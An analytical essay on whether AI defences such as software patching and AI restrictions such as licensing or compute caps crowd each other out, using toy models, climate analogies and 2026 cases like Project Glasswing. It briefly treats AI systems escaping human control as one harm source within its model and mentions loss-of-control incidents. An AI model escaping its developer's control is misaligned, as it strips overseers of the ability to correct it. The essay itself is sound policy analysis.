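# Risk compensation between defensive investment and political support for AI restrictions

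## Two worries about AI defences and AI restrictions

Societies have two broad ways to reduce the harm that people do with artificial intelligence, or that AI systems might do on their own. They can protect likely targets by patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and teaching staff that a familiar voice on the phone may be faked. Or they can restrict the AI itself by licensing it, capping the computing power used to build it or delaying its release. Governments can do both at once, but each approach makes the danger look smaller, and both compete for the same budgets and political attention, so progress on one might weaken support for the other.

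In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave a fixed group of companies access to Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. This effort, Project Glasswing, was meant to let those companies repair their own systems while keeping the model away from attackers, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). By early December the US Senate also had a licensing bill, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). If the patching goes well and newspapers report it, a senator who leaned towards the licence because of cyberattacks would have one fewer reason to vote for it.

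That senator may be right. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in June that the project was finding many vulnerabilities and that almost none had a patch yet. He also found the data odd and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. A senator who counts the flaws found rather than those fixed would give up the licence in exchange for protection that does not exist. A licence might also guard against dangers that software patches cannot address, such as help with biological weapons.

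The opposite worry is that restrictions on AI could lead organisations to invest less in defences. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let CAISI, an AI standards body in the US Commerce Department, hold companies to limits on the inputs to frontier models. Computing power is the obvious input to limit. Suppose such a limit is in force, and a hospital that needs a new scanner is also considering a bigger security team to defend against AI-assisted hacking. Its finance committee might believe that Washington has dealt with AI, and buy the scanner instead of expanding the team.

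Health care is a bad place to make that saving. Hackers, increasingly helped by AI, attack it more than any other sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. In *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*, Geller (2026) describes security teams too understaffed to monitor the AI tools their employers have adopted. Geller's earlier article, *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, attributes the sector's exposure to regulatory failures, tight funding and consolidation. A cap on future training runs would not remove the models that attackers already have.

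The senator and the finance committee are inventions. The bills, the patching drive and the state of hospital security are not.

### The terms

Hardening, or defence, means measures that make attacks less likely to succeed, accidents less likely to happen, or either less damaging, without limiting who has AI. Other reports use different terms for roughly the same idea. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "resilience", with examples ranging from DNA synthesis screening to media literacy programmes.

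A restriction is a rule that limits the building, release or use of AI systems. The MONITOR Act is one. The Ban Superintelligence Act, described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), is more drastic. It would require laboratories to get a permit to work on "advanced" AI, and a new federal department could move the threshold as the technology advances. Some measures are hard to classify as hardening or restriction. Securing the files that make up a trained model takes ordinary computer security, but it counts as restriction because its purpose is to limit who has the model. Screening DNA orders is hardening, since it limits who can buy DNA without limiting access to AI.

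Risk compensation is taking more risk, or dropping other precautions, because one feels better protected. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) distinguishes it from a stronger idea, risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to return to it after any change. Homeostasis, unlike risk compensation, would imply that people tend to cancel whatever protection they notice. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell points out that more dangerous behaviour can offset a safety improvement partly, fully or more than fully. When such behaviour cancels some or all of the benefit of a safety rule, economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety.

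The term "moral hazard", which most people use here, fits rather badly. Strictly, it means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace it to nineteenth-century insurers, some of whom used it for arson committed for the insurance money and others for simple carelessness. Economists later narrowed it to changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect, as when an owner skips expensive fire protection because the building is insured. Climate writers then broadened it to cover the fear that removing carbon from the air, or reflecting sunlight away from the earth, would weaken the will to cut emissions. The climate economist Gernot Wagner, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, calls that use a misnomer for something simpler, one measure crowding out another.

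The strict sense is worth keeping separate for AI. A senator who stops supporting a licensing requirement after a drive to patch software has not shifted the loss onto anyone new. A hospital that skimps on security has partly shifted the loss, since patients suffer when its systems go down, but it would have an incentive to skimp whether or not computing power was capped. Weak hospital security is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a restriction has made anyone complacent.

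Crowding out means that one measure lowers support for, or spending on, another, and crowding in means that it raises them. Whether a society ends up safer depends on residual risk, the expected harm that remains after all the measures and all the responses to them, and not just on which of these effects occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-assisted attacks would do 100 units of harm a year, that a licensing law would halve whatever harm remained, and that a patching drive stops the law from passing. If the drive prevents 60 units, residual risk is 40, which is worse than the 20 the country could have had with both measures but better than the 50 with the law alone. If the drive prevents only 10 units, residual risk is 90, and the country would have been safer with the law alone.

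### Who might compensate

At least three groups, each with different information, make separate decisions about AI defences and restrictions, so society does not trade one off against the other as a single actor.

Voters and legislators decide on both restrictions and public money for defence, so either measure could reduce their support for the other. They mostly see announcements. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises an older review by James Hedlund, who found risk compensation in only some settings, depending on how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. A national patching campaign may be highly visible, but a single voter has almost no control over AI policy, which is reason enough to be cautious about applying findings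 on drivers to electorates.

AI developers decide how capable a system to build and how soon to release it. If a new safeguard lets a company ship a model that it would otherwise have held back, the company has traded some of the added safety for capability. This can happen only if developers were already holding back. A commenter on Trammell's post doubts that they currently show this "meaningful restraint", and if they are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax when safeguards improve. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, risk compensation can arise without any rivals, but rivalry often makes it worse.

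The organisations that would have to pay for defence, such as hospitals, power companies, software firms, town councils and national treasuries, could also spend less on it because a restriction, or somebody else's defence, seems to have removed the threat. A hospital might assume, for example, that large software companies are now catching all the bugs. Most of these organisations have no say over the restriction. A legislature might pass a compute limit as an extra layer of protection, only for thousands of budget committees to treat it as a replacement for their own defences, without anyone having weighed the overall trade-off.

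### Four positions

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that states should keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", much as they control nuclear and chemical weapons. They propose three measures. Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. They use "AI security" to mean technical safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

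Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, answered them in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that the danger is real but thinks indefinite control would fail, because any given capability soon becomes cheap to reproduce. She wants governments to concentrate on the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing in leading models and its becoming widely available. She wants them to use that time for measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and overhauling the security of power grids. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, and is much less hopeful about adapting to them. She also concedes that very fast progress could leave the buffer too short.

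Neither piece is mainly about how people react to feeling protected. On that, one can hold at least four views.

One worry is that investing in defences weakens political support for restrictions. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a related argument. It compares safety measures to a rock climber's chalk, which lets her climb higher before she falls, so if she is bound to fall, the chalk makes the fall worse. Likewise, if an AI system keeps gaining power, if a failure does more damage the more powerful the system is, and if a safety measure only postpones the first failure, then the measure does harm. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions are strong, and the argument is about how powerful a system becomes before it fails, not how legislators vote. The political version is better developed for climate. Jebari and colleagues list three routes, taken from earlier work, by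 which a technical fix could delay emissions cuts: individual behaviour, the way people come to frame their options, and entrenched economic and political interests. Wagner considers the crowding out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and expects vested interests to exploit it, though he does not think this is a reason to stop research. I think the route through interests carries over to AI most easily, since a lobbyist can cite a patching drive to argue against a licensing bill without feeling any safer.

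Others hold that restriction undermines defence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, write that relying on nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses". The Stimson Center extends this criticism to funding, noting that the Trump administration tightened access to Mythos in the same year that it proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But a government can cut an agency's budget for many reasons, and nothing in the essay ties the cut to the access controls. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions keep the best tools from defenders. That may be a serious harm, but it is not risk compensation, because it would happen even if everyone stayed as frightened as before. People can also neglect defence because they think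 it is hopeless. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) attributes the scarcity of planning for loss-of-control incidents to an assumption that nobody could manage one.

Substitution between defence and restriction can also be seen as sensible. Wagner, in *Geoengineering: the Gamble*, says that some of the riskier driving that seat belts invite "might be perfectly rational", since driving faster has its advantages. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, similarly argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when a less restrictive alternative, such as investing in resilience, could deal with the risk. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise shifts the emphasis from denying computing power to hardening the systems in use. On this view, a senator who loses interest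 in a licence after a successful patching drive may have done nothing wrong. The relaxation is rational offsetting if it is no larger than the real improvement justifies, and excessive compensation if it is larger. People who agree on what the senator did can still disagree about which it was, because they disagree about the purpose of the licence.

Finally, each measure might strengthen the case for the other. Toner favours limited delays in open release because they lengthen the adaptation buffer, and Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI. Delay and defence may work better together, since delay helps little unless defenders use the time. Whether doing one makes people want the other is a separate question, and the hopeful precedents again come from climate. Wagner and Zizzamia, in *Green Moral Hazards*, describe "inverse moral hazards", where talk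 of a technical fix draws attention to the underlying problem. Jebari and colleagues observe that a sea wall might make people more willing to emit or might make climate change feel more real to them. They also warn that presenting two measures as substitutes may itself encourage people to swap one for the other.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

The ideal study would take many similar countries, improve the AI defences of a randomly chosen half, and track changes in their AI laws, but nobody can run it. Even a looser comparison needs defences and restrictions that have been in place for a while. The *International AI Safety Report* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and the strictest American restrictions are still bills. Research on risk compensation might have supplied methods, but it has dealt almost exclusively with personal injury and health.

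A frightening event can also hide risk compensation in the data, because it raises demand for defences and restrictions alike. In 2026, the arrival of Mythos prompted both a defensive effort, Project Glasswing, and, in June, an executive order on federal screening of selected models before release. Data from those months would show defence and restriction rising together, and would look much the same even if each were weakening the other.

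The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has a characteristic gap. Formal models show what could happen under stated assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for instance, shows that a weak safety standard can backfire if it binds only the firms adapting a general-purpose model, while suitable standards on both those firms and the model's creator improve safety. The backfire comes from firms responding to incentives, not from a false sense of security. Formal models can't establish how often the effect occurs, and Trammell states explicitly that he aims to lay out the logic of risk compensation, not to argue that it applies in any particular domain.

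Studies of drivers, athletes and patients measure real behaviour, but these people mostly control the risks they take. Records of floods and other disasters come closer to politics because they cover public works, private building and elections over decades, although hackers look for weak points in defences and floods do not. In survey experiments, researchers can tell some people about a defence and not others, which isolates its effect on opinion, but only on what people say shortly afterwards. Ordinary polls can show whether the same people favour both defences and restrictions, but not how progress on one would affect support for the other. Policy histories, such as that of the long argument over controls on intrusion software, involve real legislators and budgets, but each happened only once, while many other things were going on.

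## When stronger defences should lower the demand for restrictions

A legislature that worries about both AI-assisted attacks and the burden of its own rules should usually want lighter rules once defences improve. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much lighter. The legislature chooses a level of restriction, R, of zero or more. Expected annual harm from attacks is 100·s·e^(−R), where s is the share of attacks that get through the country's defences. Without any hardening, s is 1, so a country that also has no restrictions expects 100 units of harm a year. Restrictions impose a burden of 10R units through unbuilt products, paperwork and slower research. The model leaves out the cost of hardening.

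The term e^(−R) means that each small increase in restriction removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. Raising R by 0.01 removes about 1 per cent of the harm and costs 0.1, so it is worth doing only while the harm is above 10. A legislature that wants the lowest total of harm and restriction costs will therefore tighten its rules until expected harm falls to 10. With s at 1, reducing harm from 100 to 10 takes an R of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10). The restriction costs 23.0, which brings the total to 33.0.

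Now suppose a patching drive halves the share of attacks that succeed. The harm starts at 50 instead of 100, and an R of 1.61 is enough to bring it down to 10. Expected harm is the same as before the drive, but the total has fallen to 26.1 because regulation is lighter. The country is better off if the patching cost less than 6.9 units. Someone who counted only the damage from attacks would see a complete Peltzman effect and might conclude that the patching had been pointless.

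Relaxing restriction to 1.61 is rational offsetting. If the legislature had refused to relax, harm would have fallen to 5, but the total would have been 28.0. The country would have been safer but worse off overall, because the burden of the extra restriction would have exceeded the harm it prevented.

The offset is complete only because each unit of R costs the same. If the cost per unit rises as restrictions tighten, the legislature keeps part of the gain as lower expected harm. For example, with a cost of 5R² instead of 10R, halving s lowers expected harm from 17.5 to 13.3.

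Economists find this sort of substitution unremarkable. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that after an investment in solar panels, a given investment in energy efficiency cuts emissions by less, and vice versa. Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, applies the economics of substitutes to geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight). Reynolds argues that cutting emissions by less because geoengineering works could leave people and the environment better off.

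### When people overrate the defence

Problems arise when the legislature misjudges s. Suppose the patching drive has halved successful attacks, as before, but legislators believe it has cut them by three-quarters (s = 0.25). They set R at 0.92, expecting harm of 10, but the actual harm is 20 and the total is 29.2. If they believe that nine attacks in ten now fail, they see no case for restriction and drop it. The total is then 50, well above the 33.0 it would have been if nobody had patched anything.

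| Situation | True s | Believed s | R | Expected harm | Cost of restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Hardening, correctly judged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 10.0 | 16.1 | 26.1 |
| Hardening that nobody notices | 0.5 | 1 | 2.30 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Hardening, somewhat overrated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| Hardening, badly overrated | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

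A defence can thus be worthwhile even if legislators overcompensate for it. At a total of 29.2, they have relaxed by more than the patching justified, but the country is still better off than without the patching. *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research* draws a similar distinction for climate policy. If geoengineering promises to be effective enough, it may justify some reduction in efforts to cut emissions, but a reduction that is too large or badly planned could be worse than the "baseline portfolio", the policies that governments would have chosen without further research on geoengineering. In the legislature's case, the break-even point is a believed s of about 0.19. Legislators who think their defences stop more than 81 per cent of attacks, when they really stop half, would have done better with no defences.

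Overrating a defence also adds more to the total than underrating it by the same factor. If k is the true s divided by the believed s, the mistake adds 10(k − 1 − ln k), as long as the legislature keeps some restriction. Overrating the defence by believing s to be half its true value adds 3.1, while underrating it by believing s to be double adds 1.9. This is a reason to relax restrictions cautiously when there is little evidence on a defence.

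Most legislatures also vote on bills rather than choosing any level of R they like. Suppose the only options are no law and a law fixed at R = 2.30, which costs 23.0 and removes nine-tenths of the harm. The law is worth having whenever s is above about 0.26, so a patching drive that halves successful attacks, lowering s to 0.5, shouldn't change any votes. But if legislators believe that s is 0.25, they will narrowly reject the law, and the total will be 50 instead of 28.0. When they could choose any R, the same misjudgement raised the total by only 3.1 units. The senator deciding whether to back a licence faces a yes-or-no vote like this one, although she might be able to amend the bill.

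"Clean coal" may be a real case of the error. Lean (2024) writes in *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* that several governments used the promise of capturing carbon from power stations to justify keeping inefficient coal plants or building new ones. At the Hazelwood plant in Australia, the technology could capture only 0.05 per cent of emissions, so s in the model was 0.9995. But Lean says the technology served "tacitly" as a justification, and governments had other reasons to keep coal plants open, so it is hard to know how many would have closed otherwise.

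The model can also estimate the value of better information. Suppose s is either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds. A legislature that has to vote without knowing which should act on the average, 0.5, and can expect a total of 26.1. If it could find out first, it would drop restriction in the good case and keep it strict in the bad one, lowering its expected total to 21.0. Reliable figures on how many flaws have patches would therefore be worth about 5 units to this country, and more if repeal were hard to undo. This is one way to measure what is at stake in Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withheld the details of Project Glasswing. Formal work on decisions of this kind, where better information is expected later, dates to the 1970s, according to *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics of protection against risk by Courbage, Rey and Treich.

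### When the restriction covers something else

Legislators who judge a defence correctly can still relax a restriction too much if they forget its other purposes. Suppose that half of the 100 units of harm comes from hackers and half from AI systems that escape human control, and that restriction reduces both in the same proportion. Patching hospital software well enough to defeat every hacker would still leave 50 units of harm, because patches do nothing to keep an AI system under its developer's control. The right response would be to lower R to 1.61. A legislature that had passed its licence because of hacking, and repealed it when the hacking stopped, would end up with a total of 50.

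The climate debate has a close parallel. Lin (2013) points out in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* that reflecting sunlight would cool the planet but do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic. When a reader noted that the manuscript of the 2015 article left out acidification, Reynolds (2014) replied that it was one of the many advantages and disadvantages of the available options, and not fundamentally different in type from the others. Reynolds is right that such a danger can be counted with the others, just as the hacking and loss-of-control example counts both dangers in one sum. But the sum is right only if somebody remembers to include the danger that the new defence doesn't address, and a well-publicised success against hackers makes that danger easier to forget.

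How much this matters depends on whether legislators can relax one part of a restriction and keep the rest. If a law has separate provisions for models that can find software flaws and for models that might evade control, they can relax the first provision and keep the second. A limit on computing power is harder to divide, because it applies before anyone knows what a model will be able to do.

### When someone else bears the loss

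A defence may also protect politically influential people better than everyone else. Suppose large companies and small towns each face half the potential harm and pay half the cost of restriction. The companies have security staff who install patches promptly, so s falls to 0.25 for them but only to 0.75 for the towns. The average is 0.5, so R should be 1.61. If the legislature listens only to the companies, it will choose 0.92 and the total will be 29.2, the same as when legislators overrated the patches. This time the companies have judged their own risk correctly, but the legislature has ignored the towns, which suffer 15 of the 20 units of harm.

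This comes closest to moral hazard in the strict sense, but a legislature that bears too little of the loss does not always relax restrictions too much. If it always counts only half of the harm, perhaps because the rest falls on other countries, it sets R at 1.61 before the patching and 0.92 afterwards, both of which are too low. But it relaxes R by 0.69, as much as a legislature that counted all the harm would, so a researcher who measured only the change would miss the error.

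AI developers have a similar reason to prefer too little restriction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which don't own enough to pay for all the damage they might cause. They can lose no more than they own, and the prospect of a government bailout can reduce their expected losses further. A developer that campaigns against a licence after a patching drive would bear the full cost of the licence but only part of the harm from its absence. Its opinion of how much the patches have achieved therefore deserves less weight, though it could still be correct.

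Organisations that install defences can shift losses too. Courbage and colleagues report work by Howard Kunreuther and Alexander Muermann on people whose lack of protection can harm others, as when an infected computer infects its neighbours. If these people can't coordinate, each invests too little in protection, because part of the benefit goes to someone else. A legislature that relaxes restrictions because good patches exist would then be counting on organisations to install more patches than their own interests justify.

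### When each makes the other more useful

In the basic model, a stronger defence always lowers the best level of restriction, because it leaves less harm for restriction to remove. A classic result about insurance shows how this effect can reverse. In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a danger besides buying insurance. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller, as sprinklers do in a fire. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as strong locks do with burglary.

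Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. When insurance gets more expensive, people buy less of it and more self-insurance, such as sprinklers. Courbage and colleagues explain that insurance affects the incentive to buy locks in two ways. Insured owners lose less in a burglary, so preventing one is worth less to them. But if the insurer charges less for a house with good locks, each lock also saves them money on the premium. The second effect can be large enough for insured people to take more care than uninsured people.

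Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, say that self-protection and insurance can be complements largely when insurers monitor care and reward it with lower premiums. They think insurers are unlikely to do this under typical health policies, which charge according to the average risk of a whole community. Insurance against workplace accidents fits the theory better. Lin reports that more generous benefits lead to longer claims and more reports of accidents, but that injuries do not necessarily increase. Researchers attribute the latter to premiums that rise for employers with poor safety records.

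Price can affect the demand for AI restrictions as it does for insurance, even though restrictions prevent harm instead of paying for it afterwards, and no outside insurer offers a legislature a discount for good defences. Suppose each unit of restriction costs c instead of 10. The best R is then ln(100s/c). Better defences reduce s, which lowers R, but if they also reduce c by a larger proportion, R goes up. For example, if s is halved and c falls from 10 to 4, the best R rises from 2.30 to 2.53. This might happen if defenders built tools for testing models that regulators could also use to check licence applications. Ordinary software patches probably wouldn't have that effect.

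When the price of insurance stays fixed, better self-protection can lead people to buy none at all, which Ehrlich and Yin call a "corner solution". The legislature also reaches a corner solution when s is 0.1. If nine in ten attacks do fail, harm falls to 10 without any restriction, and repeal is correct. Legislators also chose repeal with the badly overrated defence in the table, when half of all attacks were still succeeding.

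Courbage and colleagues describe work from 1991 in which insurance can become a complement to self-insurance if the self-insurance might fail when needed, because the worst outcome is then to suffer the loss after wasting money on protection. The basic legislature would not treat laws and defences as complements for this reason, since it cares only about averages. A legislature that particularly feared the worst case might want a law as a backstop to untested defences.

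Timing gives a simpler reason to want both patching and a delay in release. Suppose attackers who get a new model on the day of its release will do 100 units of harm. Patching alone prevents only 10 of them, because attackers exploit most of the flaws before anyone fixes them. A six-month delay does the equivalent of 10 units of harm and prevents none of the attacks' harm on its own, because the attackers wait. With both measures, defenders repair their systems before attackers get the model and prevent 60 units of harm. Leaving out the cost of patching as before, total losses are 90 with patching alone, 110 with delay alone and 50 with both, so the delay is worthwhile only when combined with patching.

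Toner's argument for using the adaptation buffer implies that legislators should end the delay once the patching is complete. A drive to patch software can therefore be a good reason to support a restriction at first and to lift it months later.

Jebari and colleagues, writing about geoengineering, argue that an insurer can do little except adjust the policy it sells, whereas a government can adopt several measures at once and use one to limit the side effects of another. They think governments should compare whole packages of policies. They also suggest that people would be less inclined to neglect emissions if governments presented geoengineering as a way to buy time for cutting them. That is a conjecture about psychology, and presenting geoengineering this way wouldn't ensure that anyone used the time well.

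Reynolds also raises the theoretical possibility of an income effect. A society that has dealt cheaply with part of a danger is richer than it expected to be, and it may spend some of the savings on more protection of other kinds. The legislature in the model does not do this, because it counts a unit saved on restriction only as a saving. The effect would have to be strong to outweigh the ordinary tendency to substitute defences for restrictions.

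### Whether "moral hazard" names a wrong

Total cost is a narrow basis for judging a legislature, and many people who complain of moral hazard are objecting to something else. The philosopher Benjamin Hale examined fifteen versions of the complaint about geoengineering in a 2010 talk, *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, and published a chapter on the subject in 2012, *The World that Would Have Been*. These versions include the complaints that geoengineering lets polluters escape responsibility, that it encourages hubris, and that some countries will rely on others to do the work. Hale argues in the talk that there is nothing inherently moral about moral hazard. Taking more risk because of better protection is not wrong in itself, so a critic needs a separate argument to show what the wrong is.

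This clears up some disagreements about AI. One objection to patching is that it excuses AI companies for releasing dangerous models. If the objection is to the harm those models do, it weakens as patches prevent more of that harm. If it is that companies should answer for what they release whether or not anyone gets hurt, the value of s is irrelevant, but supporters have to defend that principle directly. Hale is open to such principles. He thinks the amount of fuel people burn matters even if scrubbers clean the exhaust, for reasons other than risk, harm or cost. Lean also separates intrinsic objections to a technology from the claim that it will change people's behaviour and leave the world worse off.

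Excessive compensation is still a worry if Hale's argument is right. The legislature that ends up with a total of 50 has made its citizens worse off, and critics can object to that without a special theory of moral hazard. But Hale's argument does mean that pointing to compensation isn't enough. A critic must also show that people overrated the defence, overlooked a danger it doesn't cover, or harmed someone else by relaxing.

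Lin thinks geoengineering is likely to fail such a test. He accepts that the insurance analogy is imperfect, because the public that would approve geoengineering would also suffer if it went wrong. But he worries that people will mistake a partial remedy for a comprehensive one. As evidence, he cites many cases in which people took more risk once they had protection, including insured patients, banks with guaranteed deposits and builders on flood plains.

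The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Lin draws from it. He describes moral hazard and risk compensation as, at their core, rational responses to reduced risk. A rational response to a partial remedy would be a partial relaxation, as when the legislature lowers R to 1.61. Many of the responses on Lin's list do damage because someone else bears the consequences, and by his own account this is less true here. To show that the public would relax too much, he needs evidence that people misjudge partial remedies, and he turns to the psychology of risk perception for it.

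Lin's comparison with climate adaptation, such as preparing for floods and heat, is probably more useful for AI. Policymakers in the 1990s largely avoided discussing adaptation for fear of weakening support for emissions cuts, and Al Gore, then a senator, called it "a kind of laziness". Efforts to cut emissions faltered anyway. Lin says that because governments avoided adaptation, there is little evidence on whether it would have undermined those efforts. He still expects it to be less of a hazard than geoengineering, since people are unlikely to see it as more than a partial response. Most hardening against AI is similar. A patched hospital system or a stockpile of masks doesn't look like a solution to AI risks in general, unless someone who wants to avoid regulation presents it as one.

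Lin and Reynolds disagree most sharply about the burden of proof. Lin thinks risk compensation is common enough that anyone who dismisses it for geoengineering should produce convincing evidence. Reynolds thinks anyone who wants to restrict geoengineering research must show that compensation is likely, that it would be harmful, and that people would be safer without the research. Reynolds considers the general evidence on risk compensation inconclusive and notes that early studies of geoengineering suggested, if anything, the opposite.

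Their dispute is about whether to hold back the partial remedy. For most AI defences that would be perverse, because leaving hospitals open to attack to keep senators worried would cause a certain harm to avoid a speculative one. *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument* suggests a less harmful option, in which researchers go ahead but take steps to make an unjustified relaxation less likely. For a patching drive, that could mean publishing the number of flaws found as well as the number fixed, and naming the dangers that no patch will address.

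## How developers respond when their systems are made safer

Safety work makes it less dangerous to build a more capable AI system or release one more widely, so a developer may respond by doing either. Even if it judges the safety work correctly, it can end up taking more risk than before. A legislature that judges its defences correctly might instead relax its rules until expected harm returns to its original level.

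Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows how this can happen with a single lab that has no rivals. People outside the lab do an amount of safety work, S, and the lab then chooses C, how capable and widely used its system is. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and a safe system is worth C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which decreases with C and increases with S.

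As capability C rises, the lab's payoff grows at a rate of 1/(C + k) and its chance of survival shrinks at a rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, even a weak system is too dangerous to be worth having, so the lab builds nothing.

Suppose that k is 1. With S at 2, the lab chooses a C of 1, and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. Outsiders then double S to 4. If the lab kept C at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78 per cent. Instead, the lab triples C to 3, and the chance falls to 47 per cent.

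The lab's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so the lab has not made a mistake. But someone who values capability as the lab does and puts k above about 6 would prefer that the extra safety work had never happened. The same response can therefore be rational offsetting by the lab's values and excessive compensation by the public's.

The result depends on k. If the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, k is 0 and the chance of survival is 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Safety work lowers that chance when k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical.

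### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result with vegetables. If a government pays for better ways to grow carrots, carrots get cheaper and people will probably eat more of them, but they may well eat fewer potatoes. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Doubling S lets the lab have twice the capability at the same risk, as if the price of carrots had halved. The lab sets C + k equal to S, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. Because k is fixed, C more than doubles, and risk goes up.

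Aviation followed a similar path at first. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Trammell attributes this to the limited benefits of recklessness, since even flying as dangerously as possible would save passengers only a little time and money.

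A ceiling on useful capability has the same effect in the model. The table keeps k at 1 and compares a lab that can always gain from more capability with one that gains nothing beyond C = 3.

| Safety work, S | C, no ceiling | Survival | C, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

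With the ceiling, safety work lowers survival until the lab reaches the limit and raises it after that. In this example, survival is 61 per cent at an S of 2 and doesn't return to that level until S reaches 6.

A law can also set the ceiling. If a regulator caps C at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival to 78 per cent, because the lab cannot respond by increasing capability. Trammell mentions a policy that would raise S and cap C together. Here the restriction makes the safety work more useful. If legislators repealed the cap because the technology had become safer, survival would drop to 47 per cent, lower than before the improvement.

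The lab in these examples knows the true risk. A lab that always believes S is twice its true value would choose a C of 3 when S is really 2, and the chance of survival would be 22 per cent. Doubling S would then lower it to 17 per cent. This lab is far more dangerous than a well-informed one, but more safety work raises risk in both cases. Overconfidence strengthens the compensation when the lab overrates each new improvement. Trammell would therefore prefer safety work that people underrate.

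### Whether developers are holding back

A lab that exercises little restraint has little to relax when its systems become safer. In 2024, Trammell largely agreed with a commenter who saw little restraint at AI companies. He conjectured that restraint would grow once systems offered enormous benefits and posed large risks, and that risk compensation would grow with it.

By 2026 at least one leading developer, Anthropic, was limiting access to a model, Mythos, as a precaution. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Less than three months earlier, it had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports Anthropic's explanation that its classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests,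 were now robust enough. The company had tuned them to err on the side of blocking harmless requests.

Better safeguards were followed by wider use, as in Trammell's model. This is also how a careful company ought to respond when its safeguards improve, and whether the public ended up at more risk than in May depends largely on how often attackers get past the classifiers. Safeguards were not the only possible motive for the release. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) noted that it came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has reasons to release its best product even without better safeguards.

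Anthropic still showed some restraint. In September it made an improved Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Both versions arrived less than three months after their predecessors, so the company's restraint was much more visible in release than in development. Trammell's C combines release and development. For now, better safeguards seem more likely to change who gets a model, and when, than how capable the next one will be.

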